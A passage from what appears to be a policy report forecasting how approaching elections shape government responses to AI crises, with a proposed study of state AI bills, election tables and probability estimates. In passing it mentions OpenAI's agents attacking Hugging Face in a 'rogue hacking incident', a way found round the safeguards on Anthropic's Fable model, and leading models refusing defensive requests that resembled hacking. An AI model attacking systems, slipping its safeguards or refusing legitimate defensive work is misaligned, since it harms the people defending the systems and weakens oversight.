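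The places in the table also differ in their laws, their industry and their relations with Washington. Nine decisions are too few to separate the effects of all these differences statistically from the effect of the date of the next vote. California, Colorado and Britain each appear twice, so the table compares only six places.

### A study of US states

American states offer a much better test because, as with insurance, they elect governors in different years. In 2026, 36 states elected a governor and 14 did not. Only Kentucky, Louisiana and Mississippi do so in 2027. A researcher can therefore compare states about to vote with others in the same month, when all face the same federal threats, new models and incidents in the news.

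The study would begin with every AI bill introduced in every state, including the many that die in committee without coverage. For each month that a legislature is in session, it would estimate the probability that a pending bill passes. It would record vetoes, weakening amendments and changes to start dates separately. Before looking at outcomes, coders would sort the bills by who bears the burden and how soon voters would notice. The theories predict that, before an election, bills imposing preventive duties move more slowly and bills imposing visible bans move faster, whereas a shortage of time would slow both.

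Start dates need a separate check because new state laws commonly take effect on 1 January. The researcher could compare the start dates of AI laws with those of other laws from the same session. An electoral motive becomes more plausible if governors facing a vote choose January more often for AI laws than for other laws, and other governors do not.

Enforcement may give a clearer result than legislation. Almost every state elects its legislators in even-numbered years, so legislative election calendars differ much less than those for governors. Most states also elect their attorney general, who can usually choose when to sue or subpoena an AI company. The study could compare attorneys general who are seeking office with those who are not, and actions against local companies with actions against outside ones. It would also need the number of complaints each office received, since an office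 may take fewer actions in a year because there were fewer incidents.

The number of bills the study needs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 10 per cent of AI bills normally pass. The table gives the approximate number needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in that rate with the usual statistical test.

| Pass rate before an election | Fall | Bills needed in each group |
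|---|---|---|
| 2.2 per cent | 78 per cent, as in insurance | 145 |
| 5 per cent | Half | 430 |
| 7 per cent | Just under a third | 1,350 |

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, so a large effect should be detectable within a few years. Detecting it would take more bills than if each were independent, because bills in the same state share a governor and often copy one another. The researcher could guard against false patterns by shuffling the states' election calendars, as Leverty and Grace did.

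Copying between states is a harder problem. New York rewrote its law to match California's, so California's decision affected a state that the study would treat as a separate case. Few states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, so most of the bills in the study would concern deepfakes, chatbots or automated hiring. An electoral effect on those bills might not appear in decisions about a dangerous model.

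## What the evidence predicts for five AI crises

A study of state AI bills would take several years, and a serious AI crisis may come first. Forecasters can still use the older research if they write down their predictions in advance and say what would prove them wrong.

### Five features to check

Five features of a crisis give a rough idea of how officials will respond.

| Feature | Favours delay | Favours a rush | Favours hiding |
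|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the harm | Only officials and the developer know | Voters already suffer or fear it | Outsiders are unlikely to find out |
| Who can be blamed | Whoever orders the action | A company, a foreign attacker or a previous government | The officials who approved the system |
| Cost of acting to the incumbent's voters | They feel it before the vote | Outsiders bear it, or it comes after the vote | Disclosure itself causes it, for example through a market panic |
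| Official discretion | No deadline or threshold | Power to act without tests or consultation | No duty to publish |
| Months to the vote | 12 or fewer | 12 or fewer, once the public knows | Matters most where outsiders cannot check the facts |

The predictions depend first on how much discretion officials have, and then on whether voters can see the harm. An approaching election should change little where the law fixes both the action and its date. Where officials do have discretion, a nearby election gives them a reason to act fast if voters can see the harm, preferably in a way that puts the burden on someone else. They are more likely to delay when voters can't see the harm but would notice the burden of acting. Officials are likely to hide information when they would be blamed for what it reveals.

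How much to adjust the forecast then depends on how many months remain before the vote. If the vote is more than a year away, the best guess is no adjustment. In the insurance study, most of the gap in the raw counts came from the last six months before the vote, so the effect at two months may be larger than the yearly average. Nobody has measured the effect at two months.

This rule would have failed in July 2026 if "visible" had meant "in the news". Newspapers covered the Hugging Face breach and the White House could easily have blamed OpenAI, but the White House took ten weeks to do anything more public than monitor the situation. The rule therefore counts a harm as visible only if voters have lost something or fear that they will. This narrower definition came after the breach, so the breach can't count as evidence for it.

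### Carrying over an effect size

Suppose a regulator far from any election has a 40 per cent chance of acting on a problem within three months, and so a 0.60 chance of not acting. If an election cuts the hazard rate by a fraction c, the chance of not acting becomes 0.60 raised to the power 1 − c. Liu and Ngo found a 45 per cent cut for banks, which would lower the chance of acting to about 25 per cent (1 − 0.60^0.55). The 78 per cent cut in *Do elections delay regulatory action?* would lower it to about 11 per cent.

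| Chance of acting far from a vote | After a 22.5% cut (half the bank effect) | After a 45% cut (banks) | After a 78% cut (insurers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8% | 5.6% | 2.3% |
| 40% | 32.7% | 24.5% | 10.6% |
| 80% | 71.3% | 58.7% | 29.8% |

The forecasts below use the 22.5 per cent cut, which lowers a 40 per cent chance to about 33 per cent. Halving the bank effect is a judgement, because no study has measured how well an effect on bank closures carries over to AI. Some discount seems right, because both large estimates depend on statistical adjustments and the simple counts show smaller gaps. Outside the two banking crises, 30 per cent fewer banks failed in the year before an election than in the year after, and regulators intervened against 14 per cent fewer insurers. Even these gaps may overstate the fall, since the year after a vote can include cases left over from the year before.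 National security officials also have more say over AI than over banks, and the 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models show that they can prevail close to an election.

One could also argue for a smaller discount, because an insurance commissioner is constrained by a capital ratio, while an official dealing with an AI model can ask for another test. A reader who finds this convincing could use the full 45 per cent.

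The choice matters less than the starting figure. If the chance of action far from an election could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent, the discounted forecast ranges from 16 to 51 per cent. Too few AI crises have occurred to narrow that range.

The discounted effect would also be very hard to disprove by counting crises. Distinguishing a 33 per cent chance from a 40 per cent one would take roughly 680 comparable crises near elections and as many far from them. Detecting an effect as large as the one in insurance would take only about 34 in each group. American insurance has hundreds of companies in some states, yet the working-paper version of *Do elections delay regulatory action?* reports an average of only 11.7 interventions a year, with one in each of 2007 and 2008. AI crises should be rarer still, so each forecast needs a sign that observers could check in a single case, such as a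 dated document.

### The coming elections

| Country | Next national vote | Two months before | Can the current leader stay on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 18 April 2027, run-off on 2 May | 18 February 2027 | No |
| Finland | 18 April 2027 | 18 February 2027 | Yes |
| Poland | By 11 November 2027 | By 11 September 2027 | Yes |
| Italy | By 22 December 2027 | By 22 October 2027 | Yes |
| Australia | By about May 2028 | By about March 2028 | Yes |
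| United States | 7 November 2028 | 7 September 2028 | No |
| India | By May or June 2029 | By March or April 2029 | Yes |
| Britain | By 15 August 2029 | By 15 June 2029 | Yes |

The French government has confirmed that the presidential election will take place on 18 April and 2 May 2027, according to the French parliamentary channel LCP's *Présidentielle 2027*. The constitution requires the first round to be held between 20 and 35 days before the president's term ends, which for Emmanuel Macron is 14 May 2027 (Xinhua, *French presidential election set for April 18, May 2 next year*, 2026). A crisis in February could therefore hardly move the election, which makes France a good test of how an electoral calendar affects a government's response.

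Britain is a worse one, because a prime minister who expects bad news can call an election before it arrives. Elsewhere, politicians have recently moved some elections earlier and others later. In its list of elections for 2026, International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, recorded a snap election in Japan in February and a two-year postponement in Lebanon. The list also includes Sweden, Brazil and New Zealand, which are useful comparisons because they all voted between September and November 2026, so their governments will be far from a general election if a crisis comes in 2027.

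Two leaders in the table, Macron and Donald Trump, can't run again, which may weaken any electoral effect, as it did in the pandemic. The forecasts for France and the United States are therefore less certain, although both men's parties will still want to keep the presidency.

### The forecasts

The table gives the chance of each response within 60 days of officials learning about the problem. For a crisis two months before a vote, that period ends around polling day. The next United States vote is just under two years away, so a crisis there this winter is the early case.

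| Crisis | Country and dates | Response within 60 days | Two years before | Two months before | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test finds a dangerous capability | US: winter 2026–27, September 2028 | The developer holds the model back at the government's request | 70% | 70% | Medium |
| | | The government publishes the reason | 40% | 33% | Low |
| Agents disrupt a public service | Britain: August 2027, June 2029 | Ministers restrict other AI systems too | 40% | 55% | Medium |
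| Biological attack with help from a model | US: winter 2026–27, September 2028 | The president orders new limits on AI models | 75% | 85% | Medium |
| Biological near miss | US: as above | Officials disclose the model's role | 50% | 42% | Low |
| Secret weakness in encryption | France: April 2030, February 2027 | The government publishes a general warning, without details | 60% | 51% | Low |
| Layoffs blamed on AI | US: winter 2026–27, September 2028 | The president announces direct help for workers | 40% | 60% | Medium |
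| | | Congress limits the replacement of workers by AI | Under 5% | Under 5% | High |

The figures for two years before a vote are judgements, based where possible on what governments did in 2026. Where the rule predicts delay or hiding, the figure for two months before a vote reflects the 22.5 per cent cut in the hazard rate. Where it predicts faster action, the increase is a guess, because no study has an effect size that transfers well. Confidence is higher where governments have already faced similar decisions.

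### A dangerous capability before release

Suppose testers find that an unreleased American model can break into the control systems of power stations. Unlike closing a bank, holding the model back would take nothing away from voters, because nobody depends on it yet. Most voters would not even know that officials had made the decision. An approaching election therefore gives officials little reason to delay that decision.

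The restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026 support a high probability for both dates. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that Amazon's discovery of a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model triggered the export controls. The probability is 70 per cent and not higher because the NSA's reviews are secret, so outsiders don't know how many worrying models it let through.

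The electoral calendar could affect whether officials publish the finding. An official who announced it in September 2028 would invite questions about which released models could do the same thing. Saying nothing would be easy, and partly justified, since the details might help an attacker.

The strongest objection is that voters like AI testing. A government two months from an election might want to advertise that its testers had stopped a dangerous model, which would make publication more likely as the vote approached. Lobbying could also matter more than either date. Liu and Ngo describe the case of Lincoln Savings and Loan, whose chairman had given $1.3 million in political contributions to five US senators. In 1987, when no general election was due, the senators intervened in a regulator's investigation of the company, which collapsed two years later and cost the federal government more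 than $3 billion.

One sign would be a model whose release date slips in September without explanation, followed by a government report in December based on tests from before the vote. Congress might get such a report published sooner. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, predicts that the new Democratic majorities will ask the government's testing centre what evaluations it is doing and whether it has stayed independent. If legislators get the results in a closed session before the election, the government would have withheld them from the public but not from its overseers.

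### AI agents disrupt a public service

If AI agents managing hospital appointments in England cancelled 200,000 of them over a weekend, patients would know at once, and ministers could blame the company that supplied the agents. The system would almost certainly be shut down within days, regardless of when the next election was. The more interesting question is whether ministers would also restrict AI systems that had not failed, such as those handling benefits or court records.

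A broad restriction is more likely shortly before a vote because it shows that the government has acted, while its costs, such as slower benefit decisions, would mostly appear after polling day. The research on state insurance regulators after storms is consistent with this. Ministers would probably also announce an inquiry due to report after the election.

The best reason for doubt is that an election limits what the government can do in practice. In Britain, Parliament dissolves up to 25 working days before polling day, so it would sit for only the first few weeks of the period. By convention, ministers also avoid major decisions that can wait during a campaign. If the failure came in June 2029, they might honestly feel unable to do more than switch off the broken system.

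An observer could tell a rushed restriction from a justified emergency measure by comparing its scope with the fault. An order covering every system that uses the same agents would make sense. An order covering all AI from one unpopular foreign supplier, including products unrelated to the failure, would suggest that officials had chosen a target before they understood the problem. The department should also have a record of testing whatever replaced the agents.

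A badly designed restriction could do real damage. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff used a Chinese model to help fight them off because leading American models refused requests that looked too much like hacking. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford told Kahn and Forlini that governments were still more likely to restrict downloadable models than to encourage them. He added that "disarming people creates an obligation to defend them". A minister who banned downloadable models in the last weeks of a campaign might leave hospitals with nothing to use against the next attack.

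### A model helps in a biological attack or near miss

Biological attacks are rare, and none is a close precedent for how a government would respond to one in which an AI model played a role. The nearest comparison is the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five Americans and made 17 others ill. Congress passed a bioterrorism law the following May, and the president signed it in June, less than five months before the midterm elections. But legislators had been working on it since the attacks, so fear probably explains the law better than the electoral calendar does. For the same reason, the table shows only a small difference between the two dates for an actual attack.

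The letters also show how slowly investigators may establish the facts. It was 2008 before the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory was responsible. Finding out whether an AI model had helped an attacker could take just as long, because investigators would need to show that the attacker learned something from it that textbooks and web searches would not have supplied.

A president two months from an election could not wait for that. New limits on the model would be a visible response and would burden few voters. They might also be sensible, because if the model had helped, leaving it available during the investigation would be dangerous. A permanent rule or an accusation against a named company would be a sign of a rush if it came before investigators had published any evidence about the model or shown any to Congress.

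In a near miss, the police arrest someone with a dangerous microbial culture and a long record of conversations with a chatbot, and only officials and the developer know what the chatbot contributed. Nobody has been hurt, so disclosure would create the fear that officials are trying to avoid. If the government had cleared the model for release, it would also share the blame. The rule therefore predicts that officials will stay silent about the model, especially before an election.

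This prediction could easily be wrong, because a foiled plot is good news for whoever is in power. An official could announce the arrest, praise the police and mention the chatbot to show how serious the threat was. Prosecutors would also have to file charges, and court papers often reveal more than ministers or presidents intend. Observers can compare those papers with the first public statement. If the statement describes an ordinary criminal and the papers contain 300 pages of chatbot conversations, officials probably left the chatbot out deliberately, although a judge may have ordered secrecy to protect the trial.

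### A secret weakness in encryption

Keeping the technical details secret was justified in December 2026 and would be again. The forecast therefore covers only a general warning that organisations should replace their encryption faster, without an explanation of how an attack would work.

Fear of blame is a weak motive for hiding the flaws in this crisis, because no minister approved them. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) described the flaws found that year as weaknesses that had always existed in the underlying mathematics. Fear of market disruption is a stronger motive. The warnings unsettled markets, and Caputo and colleagues described the government and the two companies coordinating statements to calm fears. A finance minister in the middle of a campaign would want to avoid such disruption.

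France allows an unusually clean comparison, because AI companies would probably tell several governments about a new flaw at the same time, and all of them would be dealing with the same models. If the companies did so on 18 February 2027, France and Finland would be two months from a vote, the United States nearly 21 months and Britain up to 30. An electoral motive would become much more plausible if France and Finland warned the public in late April while the other two did so in March, but there would be no sign of one if all four issued the warning on the same day.

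The strongest reason to expect the forecast to fail is that security agencies in allied countries often publish advice together, so a French minister might have little influence over the date of a joint warning. Macron himself has no further election to win. A leak could also force everyone to speak, especially since many engineers would have to know. If AI companies suddenly started replacing their own encryption faster, that would be hard to hide too.

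Outsiders could test the timing properly only if they knew when each government first learned of the flaw. For the flaws found in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI could give those dates to an auditor now. The auditor could publish them without helping an attacker once organisations have replaced the encryption.

Waiting for a convenient date would also carry a security risk. The companies' statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, a government that waits can't assume that no one else has made the same discovery.

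### Layoffs blamed on AI

According to WilmerHale, candidates from both parties campaigned on AI-related job losses in the 2026 midterms. A sharp rise in these losses would be visible to the people affected, and every politician could blame somebody else. The president could blame the companies or Congress, and from January 2027 Democrats in Congress will be able to blame the president.

Direct payments fit the older research best. They reach individuals quickly, and this was the kind of spending that won votes in Healy and Malhotra's study of disasters. A president could announce help in September 2028 by redirecting training money or proposing longer unemployment benefits, even if Congress never approved the proposal. Limits on companies are much less likely at either date. Both parties would have to agree to them within 60 days, and companies would warn that the limits would cause more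 layoffs.

A recession could make this forecast look right for the wrong reason. Governments usually help the unemployed in a downturn, whether or not an election is near, and employers may blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. The official monthly jobs report doesn't record how many people lost their jobs to AI, so the parties could argue about the cause until the election. The meta-analyses of public budgets found small electoral cycles at most, which is a reason to expect announcements more than new spending.

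The timing and duration of any scheme would help to show the motive. Payments that reached people in October and stopped in December would look electoral, especially if officials expected the layoffs to continue. The scheme would not look electoral if it lasted as long as workers normally take to find a new job.

The jobs report normally comes out on the first Friday of the month, which in November 2028 is four days before the vote. If it came out late, or if the government changed the definition of unemployment that autumn without publishing figures under the old one as well, that would also be a strong sign that officials were hiding the layoffs. If it came out on schedule with the usual tables, there would be no reason to suspect this, though the forecast that governments give more help before a vote could still hold.

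### What a few months' delay costs

A failing insurer loses money while a regulator waits, but its situation doesn't usually change drastically. AI may change much more in the same time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR, estimated that the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, the leading models could complete tasks 1.5 times as long after a two-month wait and 2.6 times as long after a five-month wait. If doubling took a year, the figures would be 1.1 and 1.3.

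METR also studied a single company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised its central estimate as capabilities improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the pace, a five-month delay now covers as much progress as ten months did then. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because, according to METR's study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to protect confidential information from competitors.

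Others think such trends exaggerate how fast AI is changing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the projected lengths were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies reported. If that gap were constant, both measures would be growing at the same rate, and delay would do just as much harm. But Naam also found the gap widening, which means that performance on real work is improving more slowly than the trend implies, so a few months' delay would do less harm.

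None of these measures tracks danger directly. A model that can finish a longer programming task isn't necessarily better at designing a virus. It would be more useful for an official to estimate how soon many other people will have the same capability. Suppose a test shows that a leading model can disable hospital networks, and six months later a model that anyone can download can do the same. Waiting two months for an election would use up a third of the time available to repair the hospitals' software. If faster progress cut the six months to three, the same wait would use up two-thirds.

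Delay could also make it harder to act. In a later study of emerging markets, Brown and Dinç found that governments were less likely to take over or close a failing bank when the banking system as a whole was weak. They called this "too many to fail". Something similar could happen with AI. An official who finds a dangerous capability in one company's model in September can restrict that model. By December, four companies may have models with the same capability, and restricting all of them would anger far more customers. The official would then have a reason to keep waiting that was unrelated to elections.

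However, faster progress might make politicians less willing to wait. In the earlier example, a hidden flaw had a 3 per cent chance of becoming public each month, and the minister kept quiet if the vote was nine months away or less. If that chance doubled every 3.6 months, because the system was doing more and its mistakes were harder to miss, the minister would keep quiet only in the last five months before the vote. Delays would be shorter, but a serious failure would be more likely during each month of delay.

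Officials can reduce the harm from both mistakes by choosing measures they can undo. The export controls of June 2026 forced Anthropic to disable two models even for its own employees, but lasted only two weeks. Such a pause is very harmful if the danger turns out to be minor, though much less so than closing a sound bank. A law could let officials impose a pause like this for 14 days and require them to publish a reason for extending it. Officials would then have less to gain from waiting until after an election.
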